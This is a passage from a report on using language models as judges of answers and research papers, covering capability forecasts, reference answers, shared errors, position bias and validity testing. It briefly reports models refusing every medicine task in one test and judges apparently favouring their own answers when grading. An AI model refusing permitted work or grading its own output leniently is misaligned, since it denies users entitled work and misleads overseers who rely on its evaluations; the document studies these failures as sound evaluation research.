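They first wrote a rubric for each of 18 demands that a question can make. Eleven are general, such as logical reasoning and attention. Five are broad areas of knowledge, such as natural science, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it takes. GPT-4o then used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, on scales from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more.

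Next, they ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Comparing a model's abilities with a benchmark's demands can explain surprising results. A small DeepSeek model scored slightly lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, even though the mathematics problems required more reasoning. GPQA was rated as also requiring a lot of knowledge of natural and applied science, which may explain the lower score.

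Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model to predict whether that language model would answer a given question correctly. The statistical model estimates the probability of a correct answer from the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They measured the quality of these predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the language model got right had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate.

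Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the figures for each model in a preprint with the same title. The table shows averages over all 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones, and the results for two OpenAI models.

| Questions to predict | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | GPT-4o AUROC | o1 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
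| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The predictions get worse as the questions become less familiar, but much less so than those of the alternative methods. On new benchmarks, a language model trained to predict success from the question's text reached 0.69, and a simpler method based on the words in the question reached 0.48. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. That number appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions.

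The drop for o1 is a concern because most leading models, like o1, are now trained to reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues suggest that there were too few very hard questions to show where such models fail, and that 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands. If they are right, harder and more varied questions would improve the predictions.

### Rank and error rate

Suppose that a single ability explains every score perfectly, as in the deep world. A simple model from educational testing gives the probability that model $m$ is right on a case in field $d$ as

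$$P_{md} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - \delta_d)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of the field. Take a strong model with an ability of 3, a weaker one with an ability of 2, and two fields with difficulties of 0 and 2.6:

| | Easier field | Harder field |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 95% | 60% |
| Weaker model | 88% | 35% |

The strong model leads in both fields. Any other models would also rank in the same order in both, so the rank correlation between the fields would be exactly 1. But the strong model is wrong in 5% of cases in one field and 40% in the other. A journal that accepts an error rate of up to 10% could use it only in the easier field.

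The general factor can't supply the missing error rate, because it is computed from correlations, which don't depend on how high the scores are overall. If every model scored 30 points lower on one benchmark, that benchmark's correlations with the others would stay the same. Principal component analysis starts by subtracting each benchmark's average score, which removes the information about the field's difficulty that the journal is missing.

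Real error rates vary even more than in the example. Zhou and colleagues report that one small DeepSeek model scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks whose creators present them as tests of reasoning. Accuracy also depends on the mix of questions within a subject. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of one set of natural science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding many more copies of the hardest questions would lower this to below 40%, although the model's ability would still be 4.3.

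ADeLe comes closer to giving an error rate because it rates the difficulty of the cases themselves. A journal could have a model rate a sample of its cases and get a forecast of the error rate without any expert verdicts. Its average calibration error of 4 points on new benchmarks is good, but the error on a single benchmark can be much larger, and even 4 points is a lot if the journal accepts only 5% errors.

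The forecasts also cover only how well a model answers questions, not how well it judges someone else's work. Zhou and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and left out those that needed long answers or had several valid ones. They removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two LLM graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answers were right. A paper with a debatable method is much more like the material they left out.

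### What a general ranking is good for

A general ranking is a sensible way to choose which model to validate first. Zhou and colleagues similarly say that average scores carry over to some extent for selecting a system, but can't be used to tell which cases it will get right and which it will get wrong. The better of two models on one benchmark is also better on another only about 75% of the time, so it makes sense to test two or three of the top-ranked models. This can take little extra work, because the journal can compare every candidate with the same expert verdicts on the same cases.

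The ranking is also useful for ruling models out. A model several years behind the leaders is very unlikely to be the best in a new field, so an expert's time is better spent on the others. The consistent gap between old and new models inflates the correlations, but it helps for this purpose.

General ability can even be used to forecast a model's error rate in a field if other models have already been tested there. In the example above, suppose the journal has tested only the weaker model and found it right 35% of the time. If the journal knows both models' abilities from other benchmarks, it can estimate the field's difficulty at about 2.6 and expect the stronger model to be right about 60% of the time. Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single index in a similar way, and reports that the scores it predicts from a model's index match the actual scores very well.

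Such a forecast can still be badly wrong if the new model has a particular weakness in the field. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored highest in Tu and colleagues' test on the tasks it attempted but refused every task in medicine. A forecast is therefore too weak a reason to use a model without testing it, though a low one can be reason enough not to pay for a test. A journal that needs a judge to be right 90% of the time has little reason to test a model forecast to be right 60% of the time.

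## Solving a problem and judging a solution

A forecast of how many problems a model can solve helps a journal only if models that are better at solving problems are also better at judging solutions. On one view, checking a solution is easier than finding it, so a model can judge work it could not have done. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. On the other view, a model that doesn't know enough to solve a problem also can't see where a solution goes wrong, so it misses the same errors it would have made itself.

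Each view is right about some judging tasks. Which one is right depends mostly on whether the judge has a reference answer, can check the solution step by step, or must rely on its own knowledge alone.

### Judging with a reference answer

*QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on computer architecture, the design of processors and memory. Its 2,671 questions include 1,124 that need a written answer. One question is about a program that multiplies two matrices. For each matrix, it asks how many different elements the program uses before it returns to the same one. A model has to trace three nested loops to answer, while a judge with the official answer (K, N × K and 1) only has to compare three short expressions.

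Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the written answers, with the official solution in its prompt. To check its grading, Prakash and colleagues sampled 100 questions and collected 925 answers from ten models. Eleven experts graded these answers, up to three per answer, and the majority decided the grade. Partly correct answers counted as incorrect.

| | Experts: correct | Experts: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
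| Claude: correct | 453 | 47 |
| Claude: incorrect | 51 | 374 |

Claude agreed with the experts on 827 of the 925 answers, or 89.4%. (The paper's introduction gives 85.5%, which doesn't match these counts.) Claude accepted 11% of the wrong answers and rejected 10% of the right ones. It was much weaker at solving problems, scoring about 52% on the questions that require analysis or design.

Claude's grading of its own answers is the best evidence that having the official solution made up for its failure to solve a question. The experts marked 45 of Claude's 100 answers wrong, and with the official solution Claude rejected 42 of those 45. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 28 wrong answers, but it accepted 8 of them (29%) when it graded itself. It accepted about 15% of the other models' wrong answers, so it may have favoured its own, although 28 cases are too few to rule out chance.

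Gemini was no better than Claude at judging overall either. It agreed with the experts on 88.1% of the answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL agreed with them on almost as many, 87.0%, but it accepted 20% of the wrong answers, nearly twice Claude's rate.

A test on Korean fire-safety law gave a similar result. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected 876 questions that people had sent to the National Fire Agency and the agency's official replies. GPT-4o answered the questions and then graded its own answers against the replies. By its own grading, it answered 24.5% correctly without documents and 59.0% with the relevant provisions. Two of the researchers graded a set of GPT-4o's answers and agreed with its verdicts in 88.3% of cases. GPT-4o accepted only about 3% of the answers that they marked wrong.

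The two researchers came from a data science department. They write that the grading needed no specialised legal expertise because they had the official reply and the relevant provisions for every question. This supports the idea that a judge needs less knowledge when it has a reference. However, the 88.3% measures the model's agreement with two people who read the same official replies, and a fire-safety lawyer might have disagreed with both the researchers and the model.

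### When the reference is incomplete

A judge with a reference tends to be too strict if the reference leaves things out. GPT-4o rejected 15% of the answers that the two researchers accepted. This happened mostly when the agency's reply was brief and the answer contained details that the reply didn't mention.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found the same problem with general-knowledge questions. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in their dataset are factually right. Judges that had only the reference list gave 26 such answers from an early sample an average score of about 0.3 out of 1. Judges that also had facts retrieved from outside sources gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

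Feng and colleagues then built a grader that accepts any answer matching the reference. Otherwise, it consults a short note drawn from Wikipedia, and it uses the model's own knowledge only if the note doesn't settle the question. They tested it on 998 new answers and had people check 400 of them. Compared with an ordinary judge that saw only the references, the grader reduced the error on right answers from 0.198 to 0.082 but increased the error on wrong answers from 0.027 to 0.073. That is a good trade-off for a benchmark, but a journal mainly concerned about missing flaws may prefer the ordinary judge, which is stricter. The method also depends on finding the relevant facts, and many questions in a specialist field can't be answered from an encyclopedia.

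### Checking a solution step by step

In mathematics, checking the final answer is often not enough to judge a solution. A student can reach the right number by a wrong argument, and a proof has no final answer to compare, because the theorem already states the conclusion. The judge has to check whether each step follows from the ones before it.

This is often easier than finding the proof. A judge may be able to confirm that an inequality holds even if it would never have thought of using it. But small error rates add up over a long proof. If a judge wrongly objects to each valid step with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, a correct proof of $n$ steps passes with probability

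$$(1-\alpha)^n$$

A model that checks proofs step by step and wrongly flags 2% of valid steps will pass only about 55% of correct 30-step proofs. Checking steps also does little to reveal what is missing, because a proof can consist entirely of valid steps and still fail by skipping a case.

Math-Shepherd, one of the methods in the survey by Gu and colleagues, trains a step checker without human labels. It has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often the model reaches the known final answer. Training with these scores raised Mistral-7B, a small model, to 84.1% on a set of school maths problems. The scores helped the solver, but this figure doesn't measure how often the checker finds a real error. An invalid step can still score well if it tends to lead to the right answer. The method also needs a known final answer, so it doesn't apply directly to proofs.

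Formal proof checkers avoid most of these problems and are the strongest example of a judge that exceeds the solver. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. The program can check a proof in number theory without any knowledge of the subject, and persuasive writing does not affect its verdict. It can also check a proof that neither its programmers nor any existing model could have found.

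Someone still has to check that the formal theorem means what the mathematician intended. Lean's standard library defines division by zero to give zero, so a formal statement can cover cases where the ordinary version has no meaning. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion has a valid proof. A specialist therefore needs to read the definitions and the statement, but these may take up one page while the proof takes up forty. A rejection is much less informative than an acceptance, since the original argument may be sound and the formal version merely incomplete. The check also doesn't show whether a theorem is new or worth publishing.

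### Judging without a reference

A journal usually has no reference answer for the papers it receives, because there would be little reason to publish a toxicology paper if someone already had the right answer to its question. Nearly 90% agreement in a test where the judge had the official solution is therefore weak evidence that the judge would be reliable in peer review.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) compares language model judges with and without reference answers written by people. The study uses 1,200 language model answers that people labelled for correctness. Some of the questions come from a new finance benchmark, including one that asks for a comparison of three methods of reporting one company's stake in another. According to a summary of the study, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. The human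 references greatly improved the judges' agreement with the human labels and reduced their preference for their own answers.

This is the most direct evidence that judges have the same gaps in knowledge as solvers. Those gaps are probably a large part of the reason judges do worse on some questions. Some questions may also be hard for anyone to grade, but if that were the main reason, a reference should have helped less than it did.

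A judge can also write its own reference answer by solving the problem first. This helped GPT-4 with the maths questions in the 2023 chat study because it could usually solve them. If the judge can't solve a problem, its reference will be wrong, and it may then reject right answers with more confidence.

Models do not reliably recognise when they lack the knowledge to give a verdict and should decline. Chae and colleagues gave five models 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each required two legal provisions, but supplied only one of the two. The correct choice was that the question could not be answered. GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time, and the other four models between 43% and 54%. Further training on legal texts lowered this rate for both models on which the researchers tried it, although it improved their answers when they had both provisions. The models were answering questions rather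 than judging answers, but a judge that lacks relevant knowledge faces much the same problem.

### Why fluent wrong answers get credit

An evaluator that cannot check the substance of an answer can still look at its vocabulary, layout and confident tone, and at whether it cites sources. These are reasonable clues to the quality of a person's work, because someone who writes like a judge has usually studied law. They are much poorer clues to the quality of a language model's work, because a model can produce the style without the reasoning.

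A Polish exam shows how large the resulting error can be. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the written entrance exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on the same case. The official examiners marked the judgments, and GPT-4o then marked them using criteria taken from the examiners' documents. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

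| Writer | Legal provisions, examiners (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) | Total, examiners | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The examiners found irrelevant case law and articles that don't exist, and they would have disqualified all three judgments for fundamental errors. GPT-4o passed all three easily, with marks within five points of each other. For the two stronger writers, its marks for language were only one point above the examiners', so nearly all of the disagreement was about substance. The examiners also found the judgments convincing at first glance, but they knew enough to correct that impression when they read more closely.

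It isn't entirely clear whether GPT-4o had a reference. Karp and colleagues write that it received the correct legal analysis, but their description of its prompt lists only a role, the criteria and scoring instructions. If it did have the analysis, a reference was not enough for this task. This may be because the marker needs legal knowledge to decide which differences between a long judgment and the correct analysis matter. In the fire-safety test, the judge only had to compare short answers.

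Three judgments on one case are far too few to estimate an error rate, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The same study still shows how much the result depends on the task. GPT-4o couldn't tell whether a legal argument was any good, but it could find what was written in a file. It extracted facts from 101 real cases, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal. Its average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was 97.7%, though some of these had the same answer in nearly every case.

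### Errors shared by judge and solver

A simple model shows why shared errors matter so much. Suppose that a judge with no reference solves each problem itself and accepts only answers that match its own. Then the share of wrong answers it accepts is

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = (1-q)\,c$$

where $q$ is how often the judge is right on the problems that the solver got wrong, and $c$ is how often the judge, when it is wrong as well, reaches the same wrong answer.

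Two judges that each solve 80% of all problems can accept very different shares of wrong answers. The first judge's errors are unrelated to the solver's, so it also solves 80% of the problems the solver gets wrong ($q$ = 80%). If it gives the same wrong answer as the solver in 25% of the cases where both fail ($c$ = 25%), it accepts 5% of the solver's wrong answers. The second judge tends to fail where the solver fails, so $q$ is only 30%, and it usually makes the same mistake, so $c$ is 80%. It accepts 56% of the wrong answers. A general ranking couldn't distinguish the two judges, because they solve the same number of problems.

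Real judges can do better than the formula by noticing a contradiction or an impossible number, and worse if they abandon a correct answer because of a confident argument. But the two quantities in the formula still matter, and some evidence suggests that models from different companies do share errors. Prakash and colleagues found that when a question left out a standard convention of the field, models often assumed something unusual, such as numbering memory by the word instead of by the byte. They could solve the problem once the question included the convention. A judge that made the same assumption and had no reference would probably accept the wrong answer. Tu and colleagues also found that, in laboratory predictions, the models' rankings agreed more with one another than with the measured results. Choosing a judge from a different company is sensible but may not help much.

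Shared errors are a particular problem when judging the newest models, because the judge may be no better than the model it grades. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by more than half.

### Where each view holds

The view that checking is easier than solving holds best where the judge can test a claim without relying on its own opinion, as with formal proofs, calculations, programs with good tests and exam questions with a full answer key. In these areas, a journal or a teacher has little reason to require the judge to be able to produce the work itself.

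The view that models have the same gaps when they judge solutions as when they produce them is more convincing in toxicology, clinical medicine and much of experimental biology, where a serious flaw is often an omission. A missing control experiment doesn't appear as an error in any sentence of the paper, so a model can detect it only if it has already learned that the claim needs that control. A model that would have left the control out of its own study is likely to overlook the omission in someone else's. The same applies to legal argument, where the model needs knowledge of the rule that should have decided the case.

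Most fields contain both kinds of work. A judge can check the dose conversions and percentages in a toxicology paper even if it could not have designed the study. A journal could therefore trust the judge to check the arithmetic sooner than it could trust it to assess the study design.

The journal can also test directly for shared gaps by giving the judge the research question before it sees the analysis and asking how it would do the study. In the example of the 200 analyses, the judge missed 4 of the 40 flawed ones. Suppose its own plans contained the same flaw as the paper in 10 of those 40 cases, and all 4 misses were among those 10. It would then have missed 40% of the flaws it would have made itself and none of the other 30, which would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. The toxicologist should then read every analysis in which the judge's plan makes the same questionable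 choice as the paper, whether or not the judge has flagged it.

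## Consistency and validity

A journal can check a judge's consistency without asking an expert, either by running the judge twice on the same papers or by running a second judge and comparing the verdicts. These checks take little effort, so researchers often report them, but a judge can pass both and still be useless.

Repeatability is how consistently a judge agrees with itself, and agreement between judges is how often two judges give the same verdict on the same case. Validity is how well the evidence supports treating a verdict as a measure of the intended property, such as the soundness of an analysis.

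Suppose two judges read the 200 toxicology analyses, 40 of which are flawed, and both flag every analysis shorter than 2,000 words. Each judge would give the same verdicts on a second reading, and the two would agree on all 200. If half of the flawed analyses and half of the sound ones are short, each judge flags 20 flawed analyses and 80 sound ones. Then 20 of each judge's 100 flags are correct, which is no better than flagging analyses at random.

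The reason is easier to see if the score of case $i$ on run $j$ is split into three parts:

$$X_{ij} = T_i + B_i + E_{ij}$$

Here $T_i$ is the real quality of the work, $B_i$ is a systematic error that is the same on every run, and $E_{ij}$ is random error. Running the judge again reveals only $E$. Comparing it with a second judge also reveals the part of $B$ that the two don't share. Neither check reveals a systematic error that both judges make, such as a preference for long papers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, treating random errors as a matter of reliability and systematic errors as a matter of validity.

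### Repeatable judges with a bias

Real judges can be highly repeatable and still have a large systematic error. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 models as judges on three public sets of paired answers and collected about 541,000 verdicts. Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1 on the chat questions from the 2023 study. It was also the most affected by the order of the answers.

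Researchers measured position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears, by showing each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time, so position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first answer. It was 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B and 12.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini scored 0.988 on repeatability. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a perfect repeatability score and a position bias of 50 points.

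A judge may also favor the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, and these leanings can cancel out in the average. Counting the pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers are swapped avoids this problem. Among 16 judges, the median share of such pairs was 9% on the chat questions and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the share was 8% on the chat questions and 25% on JudgeBench. Order is therefore most likely to matter on difficult cases, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on the harder set.

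The same judges also ranked very differently from one set to another. Llama fell from 5th place on the chat questions to 20th on JudgeBench. (The paper's abstract gives 14 places as the largest shift, but its results show this one of 15.) The ranks exaggerate the change somewhat, because the 21 judges were so close together on the chat questions that a tiny difference could move a judge several places. The percentages of matching verdicts, with ties left out, are more informative:

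| Judge | Chat questions (human preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 95.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 66.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama are 29 points apart on correctness, far more than chance could explain with 350 questions, even though they look like equally good judges on the chat questions alone. Norman and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning to make them comparable, so some may do better in normal use.

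### Validity belongs to a use

Most specialists in educational testing would object to calling Claude Opus 4.6 a valid judge and Llama an invalid one. In a 1989 chapter called *Validity*, the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test. An arithmetic test may be useful for deciding who needs extra lessons but worthless for choosing accountants. Likewise, Llama's verdicts may be good evidence of which answer chatbot users will prefer but poor evidence of which answer is right.

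Michael Kane, another specialist in testing, later turned this idea into a procedure. Whoever wants to use a score writes down the chain of claims that leads from the score to the decision, then looks for evidence for each claim. For a journal that wants to reject toxicology papers with low scores from an LLM judge, the chain might be:

1. The score follows from the rubric and the content of the paper, and not from such things as the order of the material or an error in reading the judge's output.
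2. The judge would give about the same score on another run, and to other papers of similar quality.
3. Papers with low scores really are less sound, by the standards of toxicologists or by what later research finds.
4. Rejecting papers below the cut-off does more good than harm, given how serious each kind of mistake is.

Repeatability is evidence for part of the second claim, and position bias is evidence against the first. Neither is evidence for or against the third or fourth, and the argument for rejecting papers fails if any of the four is false. A journal that only wants to choose which papers a toxicologist reads first can replace the fourth claim with one that is easier to support.

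Denny Borsboom's *Measuring the Mind* (2005) rejects Messick's view in favor of a simpler one, in which a test is valid if differences in the property it is meant to measure cause differences in the scores. Whether anyone should act on the scores is then a separate question. The dispute matters less here because a journal has to answer both questions. But Borsboom's definition suggests a useful experiment, which is to change the quality of a paper and see whether the score changes.

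Researchers have mostly relied on evidence of convergent validity, which is agreement with an established measure of the same property. For LLM judges, the established measure is usually a set of human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues use SummEval, a collection of summaries that people scored for fluency and other qualities, to show how easily this comparison can go wrong. The original annotators used a scale from 1 to 5 and looked at five summaries together. Later studies gave LLM judges scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or asked for the better of two summaries. One study gave no definition of fluency, and another used its own. A high correlation with the human scores would be hard to interpret, because the people and the judges were given different tasks.

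### The two-sided test

Chen and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that Borsboom's view suggests. They tested whether a judge's verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and whether it changes when a small edit alters that quality.

A hypothetical example from toxicology shows the difference. Researchers gave male rats a chemical every day for 90 days, and the rats' livers became heavier. The judge has to decide whether a sentence claims more than this evidence supports.

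| Version | Sentence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | In male rats, 90 days of daily dosing raised liver weight. | Supported |
| Reordered | Ninety days of daily dosing raised liver weight in male rats. | Supported |
| Widened | In rats, 90 days of daily dosing raised liver weight. | Claims too much |

The reordered sentence looks quite different but makes the same claim. The widened sentence drops only one word but now covers female rats, which the study didn't test and which may process the chemical differently.

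Two numbers summarise a judge's results:

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \text{ for neutral edits}, \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \text{ for edits that change the correct verdict}$$

where $J(x)$ is the verdict on the original, $T$ is the edit and $J(Tx)$ is the verdict on the edited version. A perfect judge has 1 for both. Neither number is enough alone, since a judge that never changes its verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, and one that changes it after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Averaging doesn't help, because both of these useless judges would score 0.5.

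In the experiment, one model wrote the edits and a second checked that the facts were unchanged. Three people then read each pair without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. This step avoids a circular test in which one model decides what another should have detected. Of 478 pairs, 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 neutral ones passed. Seven judges from other model families then graded the sentences on a scale. Because a stricter cut-off for a change of verdict raises $S$ and lowers $R$, Chen and colleagues chose each judge's cut-off so that $S$ was at least 0.90.

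On average, the judges changed their verdict after only about 5% of the neutral edits ($S = 0.945$), but also only 32% of the edits that should have changed it ($R = 0.319$). Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an $R$ of 0.56. Llama 4 Scout barely distinguished the two kinds of edit, changing its verdict after 9% of the edits that should have changed it and 2% of the neutral ones.

The judges detected 38% of edits that extended a claim to more cases, such as changing "some" to "all", and 26% of edits that made a claim firmer. They were worst at detecting deleted hedges, as when "may reduce" becomes "reduces", and caught 21% of them. Chen and colleagues had expected this because a deletion adds no suspicious word to the text. That can't be the whole explanation, since the judges detected 38% of edits that deleted the conditions of an observation.

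None of the seven judges was a company's strongest model, and the test covers only overclaiming, so the low $R$ may not apply to the best current judges or to other flaws. $R$ may also slightly understate what these seven judges notice, because a judge can notice a small change without crossing the cut-off. $S$, however, may be too high. Chen and colleagues dropped the two kinds of neutral edit that made sentences longer, because the annotators didn't agree that the meaning stayed the same, but padding is one of the edits most likely to mislead a judge.

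Still, the result undermines the common assumption that making a judge more consistent makes it better. In principle, $S$ and $R$ are independent. Taking a majority vote over several runs should make a judge more consistent, but gives no reason to expect it to notice more flaws. Chen and colleagues planned to test this but have not yet done so.

A journal could build similar pairs from its own papers. It could take sound toxicology analyses, remove the control group from a copy of each, and count how many verdicts change. A toxicologist would have to confirm that each deletion was a serious flaw, but that is much quicker than a full review. A judge that failed this test would be a poor choice for finding flaws, but the results would not give its error rate on real submissions, because authors make subtler mistakes than a missing control group.

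### Surface cues in the reference verdicts

Low responsiveness could have gone unnoticed because the usual test sets are not very demanding for a judge. Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of surface predictor on the 2023 chat votes. One used only length, another used counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and a third used short strings of characters. Across four public sets of paired answers, the best predictor reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

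| Set | Labels reproduced from surface form |
|---|---|
| Chat questions (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The percentages slightly overstate the role of form, since strings of characters carry some meaning. But a judge could beat chance on RewardBench just by always choosing the shorter answer. RewardBench was designed to stop judges from scoring well by favouring long answers, and the shorter answer is the better one in about 60% of its pairs. RM-Bench is harder to exploit because it includes each answer in three styles, so that style and correctness vary separately.

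An agreement score therefore needs to be compared with a surface predictor's score and the rate of agreement between people. The difference between these two is roughly how far a judge can beat the surface predictor by following the content. On the chat questions, two people agreed 81% of the time and the surface predictor reached 67%, which leaves about 14 points. Some of the same researchers had earlier built a set whose labels recorded how each answer was produced. A surface predictor got 99.6% of its pairs right, so even a perfect score on that set would not show that a judge follows the content.

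None of this proves that LLM judges rely on surface form. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, and Chen and colleagues accept that the fault can lie in the label set rather than the judge. The low correlation is surprising, though, because if voters tend to prefer longer answers, as Chen and colleagues suspect, a judge that matches about four votes in five should share some of that preference.

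### Judges that agree with one another

A second judge can help catch a systematic error in the first only if it makes different mistakes. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on literature reviews. In the study, 105 people who had written AI papers compared anonymous drafts on topics they knew. The drafts came from human authors and nine AI systems. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B then judged 500 of the comparisons, and DeepSeek-V3.2 served as a second judge.

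| Criterion | Qwen with experts | Qwen with DeepSeek | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 58.6% | 78.3% | 83.3% |
| Support for claims | 55.4% | 74.7% | 55.6% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 74.7% | 63.9% |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 73.9% | 55.6% |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 74.7% | 86.1% |

The experts agreed so little with one another on claims and research suggestions that the judges' disagreement with them is weak evidence against the judges. On overall usefulness, however, the experts mostly agreed with one another, as did the judges, but Qwen often disagreed with the experts. The experts ranked the human drafts first of ten, while Qwen ranked them eighth and put OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first.

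A rough calculation shows how little the second opinion is worth here. Suppose that each comparison has one right answer, given by the experts, and that DeepSeek also matches it 60.6% of the time. If the two judges' mistakes were unrelated, they would agree with each other in

$$0.606^2 + 0.394^2 \approx 52\%$$

of comparisons. They actually agreed in about 75%, so many of their mistakes must be the same. When they agree, they are right about 64% of the time, which is hardly better than one judge alone. With unrelated mistakes it would be 70%.

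The figures for Qwen and the experts are somewhat too low for this calculation, because Zhao and colleagues gave the judge half a point whenever the experts declared a tie or rejected both drafts. This can't explain why the human drafts fell to eighth place. Zhao and colleagues believe both judges reward polish and a typical AI writing style, which is plausible, but the agreement figures alone don't establish the cause.

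At least part of the problem could be corrected. When the prompt included similar comparisons, along with the experts' verdicts on them, and research suggestions from human drafts, the correlation between Qwen's and the experts' rankings of overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The suggestions may also have helped Qwen recognise human drafts, so its judgement could have improved less than this increase implies. All the topics were in AI, and judges may share more or fewer mistakes in other fields.

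### Screening without expert labels

Checks that don't require an expert can save expert time by ruling out bad judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, the dental hygiene study, had five judges score 1,200 answers from small coaching models on seven criteria. The researchers looked for missing or constant scores, compared three locally run judges with two commercial ones, and tested whether any judge favoured models from its own family.

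Some of the problems were obvious without any knowledge of dentistry. In 35 answers, the coaching model had run on until it reached its length limit, usually adding repeated or unrelated text after its advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, four judges marked these answers 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance than other answers from the same models. IBM's Granite-4.2-30B gave them 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the others, so it shouldn't be used to mark relevance. Repeating the test would not have uncovered every fault, though. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it failed to return 137 scores, and it failed again on the same items when the researchers reran them.

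The study dropped Granite because, on six of the seven criteria, its rankings matched those of the two commercial judges less closely than the commercial judges matched each other. This is a much weaker reason to reject a judge than Granite's marks on those 35 answers would have been. If the commercial judges share a bias, the rule removes the judges that don't have it. In the test of literature reviews, a judge that agreed with the experts and ranked the human drafts first would probably have failed such a comparison with Qwen and DeepSeek.

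No amount of this screening can show that a judge is reliable, as the results for invented facts illustrate. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121 of 400 answers for stating something invented or unsupported, including 39 that no other judge flagged. It may have caught 39 errors that the other four judges missed, which would make it the best of the five. Or all 39 may be false alarms, in which case at least 32% of its flags are wrong. The study's scores would be the same either way, but a dental hygienist could find out which is true by reading the 39 answers.

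## Comparing a model with experts who disagree

One dental hygienist's verdicts on those 39 answers would settle the matter only if other hygienists agreed with them. Experts in most fields disagree somewhat, and in some fields they disagree a lot. *BenGER*, the benchmark of German legal reasoning, cites an experiment by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for each exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of the grades were within one point of the exam's mean. Since the pass mark is 4 points, the choice of grader could decide whether some students pass.

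When expert graders disagree, an LLM judge tested against only one of them could look good or bad depending on which one the researchers picked. Researchers need to know how much the experts disagree with one another to tell whether the judge disagrees with them too much.

### Agreement by field

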